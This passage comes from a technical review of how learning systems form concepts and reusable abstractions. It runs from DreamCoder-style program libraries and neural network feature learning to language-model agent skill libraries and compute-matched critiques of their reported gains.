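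Wong and colleagues addressed the problem with LAPS, a version of DreamCoder that also uses a short description of each task, such as "large six gon". It estimates which words match which functions and favours libraries whose functions correspond closely to single words. For example, a general polygon function matches the word "gon", which appears in descriptions of polygons of every size. The average share of held-out drawing tasks solved rose from 43 to 82 per cent.

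Some of that improvement could have come from reading the descriptions of the test tasks. Wong and colleagues therefore took the best library from each system and ran a plain search with each, without descriptions or neural guidance. The results showed that the descriptions had helped to build a better library. The LAPS library still solved 62 per cent of the drawing tasks, compared with 41 per cent for DreamCoder's, and 93 per cent of the tasks about simple scenes, compared with 54 per cent.

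*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) added a language model that reads task descriptions and writes candidate programs, while a conventional search runs alongside it. Stitch then finds functions in the solutions, and a language model gives each one a name and a short explanation. In a text-editing domain, the model wrote several programs containing the expression "a or e or i or o or u". Stitch extracted it, and the model named it "vowel_regex". LILO could then define a consonant as anything that isn't a vowel.

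DreamCoder's language could always express "vowel", but a search would have had to find it among 26⁵, or about 12 million, ways to combine five letters. The language model had already learned the concept from its training text, so, as in Silva's result, knowledge that people had supplied reduced the search.

To test the libraries alone, Grand and colleagues again removed the language model and used a plain search. The version of DreamCoder in this comparison also had language guidance and used Stitch. The figures are the average percentages of held-out tasks solved.

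| Library | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting primitives | 22.0 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| DreamCoder | 41.6 | 91.6 | 30.6 |
| LILO | 64.3 | 92.6 | 41.1 |

The averages are over three runs, and the drawing results varied a lot between them. Even so, the gain over the starting primitives is large in all three domains, and it doesn't require the language model to be available later.

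Unlike AM, a language model uses names to work out what functions do, but Stitch produces labels such as "fn_42". In text editing, a language model solved 76 per cent of the tasks on average without a library, 53 per cent with a library of unnamed functions, and 63 per cent when those functions had readable names. In drawing, names made no difference on average, perhaps because the model described some functions wrongly. The full LILO system did better than the language model alone in all three domains only when it also used conventional search, and its lead in text editing was less than one percentage point. A library that helps a search program can therefore hinder a language model, which may be better at writing out a long expression than at using an unfamiliar function.

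More recent systems build libraries of theorems. In *DreamProver* (2026), a language model breaks a theorem into smaller goals and tries to prove them with the lemmas it has. In the sleep phase, it groups similar goals and generalises them into new lemmas. *VeriBase* (2026) extends the approach to checking software, which needs both reusable code and theorems about how it behaves. Collecting lemmas is promising because they can shorten proofs far more than definitions can.

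### Recovering Schank's primitives

In 1972, Roger Schank proposed that a small set of primitive actions could describe the events people talk about. They included ATRANS for transfer of possession (such as giving, buying and stealing), PTRANS for physical movement, MTRANS for passing on information, and INGEST for eating and drinking. Critics thought the list was arbitrary. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) tested whether a version of DreamCoder's cycle would arrive at the same primitives by compressing descriptions of events.

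Balogh represents an event as a change in a set of facts. "John gave Mary the book" removes the fact (John, has, book) and adds (Mary, has, book). The system starts with four operators, which add a fact, remove a fact, move a fact from one person or thing to another, and change a value. To describe John's gift, it selects the "move" operator and fills in four slots, for John, Mary, "has" and the book. If it creates a special operator with "has" already filled in, it only has to fill in three. By Balogh's simplified count, this saves one bit per use, and storing the new operator takes five bits, so the savings offset the storage after five uses.

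From 500 artificial events, the system formed operators that correspond to ATRANS, PTRANS and MTRANS, and with more events it also kept one for INGEST. It combined ATRANS and PTRANS into an operator for mailing something. It treated information differently from possessions, since a person who tells somebody a fact still knows it.

Balogh then compared the learned operators with Schank's on two collections of human-written descriptions, ATOMIC (everyday events and their consequences) and GLUCOSE (events in short stories). The table gives the average number of bits per event and, in brackets, the share of events that each set of operators could describe.

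| Operators | Artificial events | ATOMIC | GLUCOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four starting operators | 30.9 (100%) | 35.7 (100%) | 33.6 (100%) |
| Schank's primitives | 30.1 (81%) | 35.7 (10%) | 38.9 (31%) |
| Learned operators | 27.6 (100%) | 35.0 (100%) | 32.2 (100%) |

Schank's set does badly on the human-written events, partly because it has no operators for goals and emotions and partly because Balogh implemented only seven of the eleven primitives. The learned set covers every event, but the four starting operators could already do that before any learning. Learning helps only by reducing the number of bits, and on ATOMIC the reduction is only 2 per cent.

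The relations also came from people. "Has", "location" and "knows" were part of the encoding before learning began, and ATRANS is the "move" operator with "has" filled in. Balogh showed that the system still finds Schank's three main primitives when it starts with only two operators, one that adds facts and one that removes them, but it had the same relations in that test. On ATOMIC, the most common learned operator changes what somebody wants, but ATOMIC's annotations already include a category for what people want next, which Balogh's conversion program turns into the relation "wants".

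Balogh argues that the operators may be universal, because a library learned from one collection can describe the other with less than one extra bit per event. But these libraries do little or no better than the starting operators, which were not learned from either collection. On ATOMIC, the library learned from GLUCOSE needs 35.7 bits per event, the same as the starting operators to one decimal place. On GLUCOSE, the library learned from ATOMIC needs 33.1 bits, compared with 33.6 for the starting operators. Compression identified which of the supplied relations were common enough to justify their own operators, but a test of whether Schank's primitives are natural would have to let the system find the relations too.

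## Concepts learned by neural networks

Library-learning systems build new concepts from functions and relations that people wrote for them. A neural network's primitives are only the arithmetic operations of its units, and none of them refers to things like chess pieces or planets. Training can still produce hidden units (those between input and output) that compute quantities nobody specified, and researchers have identified some of these quantities. They have also found networks that predict very well without learning the concept a scientist would have used.

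### One gradient update

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes a light bulb wired to a row of n switches. Only k of them affect the bulb, and flipping any one of those turns it on or off. The learner has to use random examples to work out which switches matter.

Suppose a bulb depends on only the first two of five switches. If +1 means that a switch is up or the bulb is lit, and −1 means that a switch is down or the bulb is off, then the bulb's state is y = x₁ · x₂. The bulb is lit when the first two switches are in the same position. Knowing the position of just one switch doesn't help predict the bulb's state, because the bulb is lit half the time whether that switch is up or down.

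Now take a hidden unit with a weight of 1 on every switch. It adds up the five positions and passes on the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. Suppose also that other units cancel this one at the start, so the network's output f is 0 for every setting. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. If the error is ½(y − f)², the update is

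wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · average of (y − f) · a · xᵢ, counting 0 when the unit is inactive

Here η is the step size and a is the unit's output weight, which we set to 1. Since f is 0, a weight grows if its switch tends to match the bulb while the unit is active. The unit is active in the 16 of 32 settings that have at least three switches up.

| | Agrees with the bulb | Disagrees | Average over 32 settings | New weight if η = 4 |
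|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 1 and 2 | 11 | 5 | 6/32 | 1.75 |
| Switches 3, 4 and 5 | 7 | 9 | −2/32 | 0.75 |

Switch 1 agrees with the bulb exactly when switch 2 is up, and most switches are up when the unit is active. That is enough to separate the switches that matter from the rest. After one update, the unit responds more than twice as strongly to the first two. Further updates to several units can lead to a network like this one, which is right for every setting:

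y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂) − 1

With more switches, the difference is smaller and training takes longer. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on problems with up to 30 switches, of which up to four mattered. The error usually stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. Their analysis shows that training strengthens the relevant weights all along, well before the error improves. The results don't fit random guessing, which would sometimes succeed early, because none of a million runs did. The timing also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network saw.

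### Fixed and changing features

Training doesn't always change the hidden units this much. In a very wide network with the standard scaling of weights, so many weights share the work that each barely moves. The small changes add up to a large change in the output, but the hidden units compute almost the same things as before. Researchers call this lazy training, and they describe it with a function called the neural tangent kernel:

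K(x, x′) = Σᵢ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ · ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ

The θᵢ are the network's weights, and ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ measures how much a small change in weight i changes the output for input x. K is therefore large when the same changes in the weights push both outputs the same way. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives how the prediction for any input changes during training on m examples, if the steps are small:

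df(x)/dt = (η/m) · Σⱼ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) · K(x, xⱼ)

Each example's error affects the prediction for x in proportion to K. This equation holds for changing features too, but then K changes along with the weights. In lazy training K stays fixed, so a network that starts with output 0 always ends up with a function of the form

f(x) = c₁ · K(x, x₁) + … + cₘ · K(x, xₘ)

Training sets only the coefficients c. The random starting weights fix the measure of similarity before the network sees any data. This is almost literally a fixed vocabulary, since the derivatives ∂f/∂θᵢ form a list of features and training sets how much of each to use. According to the lectures, nothing that happens inside such a network affects what it learns, so this "cannot be the crux of deep learning."

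The switch example shows how many more examples a learner can need when its vocabulary is fixed. With 50 switches, three of which matter, there are 19,600 possible triples. A learner that could check every triple would almost always need no more than 20 random examples, while a fixed kernel needs thousands. After m examples, the kernel's answer is a combination of m functions that depend on the switch settings but not on the bulb. The 19,600 candidate rules are uncorrelated with one another, so m functions can account for at most a fraction m/19,600 of the bulb's variation, averaged over the triples. With 1,000 examples, that is about 5 per cent. In general, as Edelman and colleagues explain, the number of examples any fixed kernel needs grows in proportion to nᵏ.

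Edelman and colleagues prove that a network whose features change can find the k relevant switches among n with about n² examples, if it has around (n/k)ᵏ hidden units and suitable starting weights. Ignoring constant factors, for 50 switches this means 2,500 examples instead of 125,000 when three switches matter, and 2,500 instead of 16 billion when six do. However, six relevant switches call for about 335,000 hidden units. Each unit starts with weights on a few random switches, and some happen to get a selection that makes the pattern easy to detect, so a wide network in effect runs many searches in parallel. They also prove that gradient training fails on some of these problems unless the network has enough units, examples, training steps or luck to make up for the number of possible combinations. Feature learning therefore saves data here, but it doesn't remove the need for the search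 that Silva described for problems where partly correct guesses get no credit.

*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) discusses an easier version of the problem, in which some of the inputs hint at which bits matter. It reports that a network of moderate size can learn from the hints by gradient descent, whereas every kernel method of moderate size has at least a third of the loss it would get by always answering 0. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022) proves that for certain target functions, a network beats a wide range of fixed kernels, including its own tangent kernel, if we take a single gradient step on the first layer and then refit only the output weights.

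According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), whether a network is lazy depends on how its width relates to the learning rate and the size of the starting weights, not on width alone, and networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can be defined so that they evolve even in lazy training. That may be a reasonable definition, but it doesn't change the number of examples a fixed K needs.

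### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, that learned modular addition. In modular addition, sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock and 60 + 70 is 17 on a clock with 113 numbers. The network gets each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 61 comes after 60.

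At first, such a network memorises the sums in its training data and fails on the others. Much later, it begins to get the others right as well, a delayed improvement called grokking. Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it does the following, where ω is a multiple of 2π/113:

1. It places each number a on a circle by computing cos(ωa) and sin(ωa).
2. It combines the two numbers with identities such as cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb).
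3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With one circle, the right answer scores barely higher than its neighbours. If ω is 2π/113, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers on either side score 0.998. If we add the scores from a second circle, on which consecutive numbers are 41 places apart, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer about 1.84. The trained transformers used between three and eight such frequencies.

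Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by removing these components and checking the effect. They also found that the circular method forms gradually while memorised answers still dominate, and that training removes the memorisation afterwards. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) connects this with lazy training. The network first fits the examples mostly by adjusting its output weights, and the error drives organised changes in the features only later. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces which frequencies the network uses to its random starting weights, through the same kind of lottery that helps wide networks find the right switches.

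Networks trained on modular addition don't all learn the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can change the mechanism, and that one simpler type of network uses every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113. The paper argues that the different circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm.

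These networks learned to use sines and cosines without being given them, and Nanda and colleagues could recognise these functions because mathematicians had known them for centuries. It is harder to tell whether a network can have useful concepts that people lack.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could still be decoded from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not.

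They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, one for each unit in a layer. Multiplying these by the units' activity z and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Before each move, AlphaZero explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the line it preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for the sparsest v for which

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line) at every move compared

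They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something. This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught. For each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They kept the concept only if the early version learned more from this training than from training on random positions in AlphaZero's games. This step eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

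The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. For each collection, they calculated a set of basic patterns of activity, h₁, h₂, … for the human games and a₁, a₂, … for AlphaZero's. They then measured how well each set could reproduce v:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

The minimum is over the coefficients β and γ. A positive score means that patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduce the concept better than patterns from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of patterns they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 independent patterns and human games produced 7,857. The score measures what is missing from recorded human games, as AlphaZero's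 network encodes them, and not what a grandmaster is able to think of.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
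| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to that square. The advanced pawn left Black's king slightly weaker, so in AlphaZero's line White could give up the queen a few moves later and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would have been lost. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but this combination surprised the grandmaster, whose score on the concept rose from zero to two out of four puzzles.

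The study is good evidence that AlphaZero's network contains ideas that top players overlook and can learn from, but weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues used random positions as a comparison when teaching the early version of AlphaZero, but not when teaching the grandmasters. They acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

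### Outside the designer's vocabulary

As we would expect from Fodor's argument, a network's design limits training to a fixed family of functions, which can be quite restricted. According to Barak and colleagues, a two-layer network needs at least k of the cut-off units used above to represent the rule for k switches. With two units, it could not learn a rule for three switches, however long it trained.

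A network's units can encode any quantity that some setting of its weights computes, whether or not the quantity has a name or appears on a human list of concepts. For example, a network can compute whether two switches agree, or a position on a circle, without anyone writing a primitive for it. GridCoder, by contrast, could select objects by symmetry only after Ouellette wrote primitives for doing so.

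The disadvantage of learned representations is that people have to find out afterwards what the network computes, and the concepts they already have words for are the easiest to find. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. These results don't show what else the deeper layers compute.

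### Orbits without Newton's law

A network may also perform its task without forming the concept a scientist would want. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, it predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

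Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To see whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the forces, then searched for a formula that matched its new predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

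Networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello showed a similar pattern. They nearly always chose legal moves, but tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. They only needed to know the legal moves for the training task. Still, they had learned something useful about the board. After further training to judge which player had more pieces, the transformer first trained on games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that earlier training.

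Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit result to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. Nothing in the symbols indicated that interval 3,000 was next to interval 3,001, so the network had to learn the map of space from data. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the network's internal codes for these symbols, they got an R² of only 0.86. A network with such a distorted map can't calculate distances accurately, let alone a force that depends on distance. In a simpler one-dimensional problem, they found that the quality of the map followed

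1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of intervals and D the amount of data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then gave a network the plain coordinates and added noise during training, so that it learned to recover from small errors. It predicted orbits better than networks that used intervals, but it still didn't represent forces precisely. It represented the shape of each orbit, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton when he described orbits as ellipses. Newton's concept of force appeared only when the network's input was limited to the last two positions. The table shows how well (R²) a linear formula could recover each quantity from the network's activity.

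| Quantity | Network sees 100 positions | Network sees 2 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the ellipse | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| Gravitational force | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

The reason is in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + acceleration · Δt²

A network that sees two positions of a planet needs only the acceleration, which gravity determines, to predict the next one. A network that sees 100 positions can use Kepler's concept instead, fitting an ellipse to them and continuing the curve. Both were trained to predict positions, and the network with Kepler's concept did so more accurately because noise in any one position mattered less.

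This largely answers the suspicion that transformers can't represent forces, but it only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law needs two. Their planets all orbited the same central mass, so the force depended only on position, whereas the masses varied in Vafa and colleagues' study. They also looked for the force inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether it helped the network with a new task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if someone knows what to look for.

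### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that standard training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A representation is fractured when separate parts of a network redundantly handle what should be one concept, and entangled when changing one behaviour disturbs others that should be independent. For instance, a network that draws a face might compute the left and right halves separately, and a change to one eye might also distort the jaw.

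In one comparison, small networks each drew a single picture. Some learned to draw it by gradient descent, and others evolved through an open-ended search. The pictures were the same, but the evolved networks were much more orderly inside. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that ordinary tests can miss such differences because two representations can give the same results on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

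The comparison doesn't show that large networks have the same problem. A network trained on one fixed picture gets no examples of the face changing, so nothing in its training rewards a single control for both eyes. The evolved pictures also came from a website where people chose which ones to develop further, so human taste helped shape the networks that produced them.

Modular addition is a counterexample to the strongest version of the hypothesis, because ordinary gradient training on many related sums produced an orderly, circular method. The network repeats its calculation at several frequencies, but the repetition helps separate the right answer from the wrong ones. It could answer every sum in its training data well before it relied on this method, so stopping training at that point would have left a network with memorised answers instead.

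## Skills and abstractions written by language models

LILO used a language model to write programs and a compression algorithm to choose abstractions. In many newer systems, the language model chooses the abstractions too. These systems save code or written procedures from past tasks in a skill library and retrieve them for later tasks. The functions often look general and have sensible names, because the model was trained on a great deal of code. It is less clear whether a library lets a model do anything it couldn't do with more attempts.

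### Voyager

*Voyager* (2023) describes an early and influential example, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs with the language model GPT-4. Players of Minecraft gather materials and turn them into tools, which let them reach better materials. The agent works in a cycle:

1. The model looks at the state of the game and proposes a task, such as making a stone pickaxe.
2. It writes a program for the task, after reading any stored functions that look relevant.
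3. The program runs in the game. If it fails, the model reads the error messages and revises it.
4. The model judges whether the agent has completed the task.
5. If so, the agent stores the program under a short description, which it uses to find the program again.

New programs can call programs already in the library, so the cycle has the closure that Haase required. Like AM, the agent chooses its own tasks, and it made better progress that way than with a hand-designed sequence. Without the library, its progress tended to level off in the later stages.

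DreamCoder added a function such as map only when it shortened the solutions to several tasks. Voyager stores a function after a single success, on the implicit assumption that it will be useful again. This is reasonable because the language model was trained on text about programming and Minecraft. The model may also avoid mistakes that result from compression, such as fixing the side length of a polygon when it should vary. But Voyager has no equivalent of DreamCoder's bit count for measuring whether a stored function is worth keeping.

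### From code to written procedures

Research on skill libraries has grown quickly. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers up to the end of May 2026, 103 of them from that year. It identifies six meanings of "skill", including programs, written lessons, folders of instructions and small additions to a model's weights. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill more narrowly, as a separate package outside the model's weights that the agent loads only when needed, and that explains how to do something rather than recording facts or past events.

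Many skills now follow a format that the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. Each skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. The agent first reads only the skill's name and description, and opens the rest if the skill seems relevant.

Voyager's functions are explicit definitions because a computer could replace each call with the code behind it. A written instruction such as "Check the units before combining the tables", however, has no fixed expansion into simpler operations, and its effect depends on how the model interprets it. We can't count the symbols such a skill saves, so we have to measure whether the agent performs better with it.

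### Training an agent to reuse its skills

Most of these systems only prompt a model to write and use skills. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE, a method for training a model to do both. The experiments used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, for instance to message every relative who lacks a payment account. Its 750 tasks form 250 scenarios of three similar tasks each.

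Ordinary reinforcement learning scores one task at a time, so it gives a model no reason to write functions for later use. SAGE has the agent attempt two tasks from the same scenario, with functions from the first available in the second. If r₁ and r₂ are the usual scores, from 0 to 1, the rewards are

R₁ = r₁ + 1 if both tasks succeed and the second uses a function from the first

R₂ = r₂ + 1 if the second task succeeds and uses a function from the first

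Before any training, the model, Qwen2.5-32B, solved 34.7 per cent of the test tasks with an empty library but only 30.7 per cent with its own stored functions. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it to imitate solutions by a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before applying SAGE. The table shows results on AppWorld's standard test set. A scenario counts as solved only if the agent completes all three of its tasks, and tokens are the pieces of text that the model writes.

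| Agent | Tasks solved | Scenarios solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE, tested with its library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that SAGE used 59 per cent fewer tokens than reinforcement learning without a library, but the agent in the second row used even fewer, so most of that saving probably comes from imitating Claude's concise style.

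The last two rows give a cleaner test of the library because the model's weights are the same and only the stored functions differ. The library barely changed the share of tasks solved, but it cut the number of steps by about a quarter and raised the share of complete scenarios by 5.9 points. The agent's successes must therefore have fallen more often within the same scenarios. This could be because related tasks share a function and so tend to succeed or fail together.

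Retrieval was also easy in this test because the agent was told which tasks belonged to the same scenario. When it had to search for functions by their content instead, it solved 66.3 per cent of tasks and 56.0 per cent of scenarios.

### Pruning and revising a library

A library that only grows becomes harder to use, and Li reports that retrieval from a flat list can get worse with size. *SELM*, a system by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, addresses this by keeping a running utility score for each skill. After each round of tasks, it computes

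new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average score on the tasks that used the skill

SELM gives priority to skills that are relevant to a task and high in utility. A language model reads records of the agent's attempts and proposes changes to the library, but SELM accepts them only if the new library does better on a separate set of tasks. It moves failed skills to a "graveyard" and blocks their names from being reused.

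On a spreadsheet benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 44.3 per cent of tasks without skills and 56.5 per cent with SELM. Without the check on separate tasks, accuracy fell to 42.5 per cent, no better than using no skills. With a smaller model, adding five skills in the first round left accuracy at 17.5 per cent. In the second round, SELM added only two skills and marked down four, and accuracy rose to 30 per cent.

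*EASE* (2026) also reports gains from a smaller library. On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, its libraries averaged 34 skills, versus 58 in a comparable system. Its agents' success rate was 3.4 to 5 percentage points higher, and they used fewer tokens.

These systems can measure how useful a skill is because each benchmark checks the agent's answers. AM had no such check and relied on Lenat's formulas. The benchmarks' designers still decide which tasks matter, so a skill's usefulness on tasks they left out is not counted.

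### Human-written and self-written skills

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared skills written by human experts with skills that models wrote for themselves, using 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and software engineering. Programs checked the results. Human-written skills raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent across 18 combinations of model and agent software. Self-written skills made results worse on the three combinations where they were tested.

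*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 83 of the tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Luna. The table gives the percentage-point change compared with having no skills.

| Model | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −8.1 | +18.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | −11.3 | +19.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −11.5 | +24.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −2.6 | +10.9 |

*SoK* (2026) describes an earlier version of SkillsBench, in which older models scored 1.3 points lower on average when they used skills they had written themselves. Newer models haven't reversed this result, though the tasks and agent software changed between versions.

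The test is also harsh. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the model writes its skills after seeing the task and uses them immediately, so the skills cannot save work later. Li and colleagues examined the failures and found that agents sometimes never opened their own skills, put effort into writing them that could have gone into the task, or followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded. Hu and colleagues avoided some of these problems by having Claude Opus 4.6 write a skill document before testing. Without later revision, the document raised the same model's success on SkillsBench tasks from 31.5 to 34.5 per cent.

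Feedback makes a much larger difference. In Skill∞, GPT-6 Luna tries a skill on tasks, examines what went wrong and tests up to four revisions. With its revised skills, the model reached 60.7 per cent, compared with 56.4 per cent with human-written skills and 45.5 per cent without skills. The same model revised the skills and performed the tasks, so a stronger teacher can't explain the gain. But the agent without skills had no comparable practice.

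Human-written skills probably help most when they contain something the model hasn't learned well. They raised success rates by 28.8 percentage points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics, although the agents started from similar rates of 42.0 and 45.7 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the pretraining data covered each field's procedures. An agent that writes its own skills has no comparable source of new knowledge unless it learns something from its attempts.

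Even good skills are less useful if the agent has to find them. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which human-written skills to load, and dropped further when distracting skills from a collection of 34,000 were added.

### Libraries that were hardly used

The papers on LEGO-Prover and TroVE, two systems for mathematics, reported better results from libraries that the systems' models wrote. LEGO-Prover turns ordinary proofs into formal ones that a proof checker can verify. One part of the system writes the proofs, while another proves lemmas and tries to generalize them. TroVE writes Python programs to answer competition problems and stores helper functions.

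In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined whether library-learning systems reused what they stored. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were in the model's input when it solved a problem, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. When they matched lemmas by name alone, they still found only a handful that appeared in more than one solution.

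TroVE's final libraries contained 15 functions. Across 3,201 problems, only two of them contributed to later correct solutions: a test for perfect squares, once, and a test for primes, twice. Tests for primes appear many times in a language model's training data, so storing another one adds almost nothing.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then tested LEGO-Prover and TroVE without the opportunity for reuse. When each problem had its own store, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer of the 12 problems tested. TroVE normally writes 15 programs per problem, five of which can draw on the library, and chooses the most common answer. When it still wrote 15 programs but had no library, its accuracy rose on three of the four subjects tested, including from 25.8 to 29.0 per cent in number theory.

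They concluded that the gains probably came from other parts of the systems, such as LEGO-Prover's attempts to correct failed lemmas and TroVE's vote among many attempts. The model could still have used old lemmas as loose examples without copying them. A follow-up paper, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), measured how much of each lemma's text appeared in the solutions. The model did adapt retrieved lemmas, but usually for only one problem each. Retrieved lemmas were no more likely than others from the library to resemble parts of two different solutions.

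### The same budget without a library

A company deciding whether to turn on a skill library needs to know how much the agent improves in total, including any gain from extra computation. Testing whether the library itself is responsible requires giving an agent without one the same computing budget. Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, separates these two comparisons and describes a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from added skills could disappear when the agent without them got 15 steps instead of 10 and a shortened view of each page. These changes matched the budgets only approximately.

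Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran this comparison for LEGO-Prover. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as an attempt by a simpler method that prompts the model directly for a formal proof. With o3-mini, it cost 14 times as much. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Each model had a different selection of problems, so the rows aren't comparable.

| Model | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
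|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

Giving LEGO-Prover fewer attempts might be unfair if a library needs time to become useful, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also ran the simpler method for longer, until it had cost about as much as the full LEGO-Prover. The simpler method still did about as well or better.

*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) found that the baseline in the original evaluation probably had far fewer attempts than TroVE. The reported accuracy was 12 per cent for the baseline and 20 per cent for TroVE. When the baseline generated 15 programs per problem, as TroVE did, it reached 24 per cent. TroVE reached 25 per cent after the re-evaluation corrected an error in how it counted votes.

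They also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, which doesn't depend on how well a system chooses among its answers. With 15 samples, TroVE scored 44 per cent and the baseline 43. The gap stayed about the same up to 75 samples, so the library barely increased the number of problems the model could solve, at least for a small, older model on short mathematical problems.

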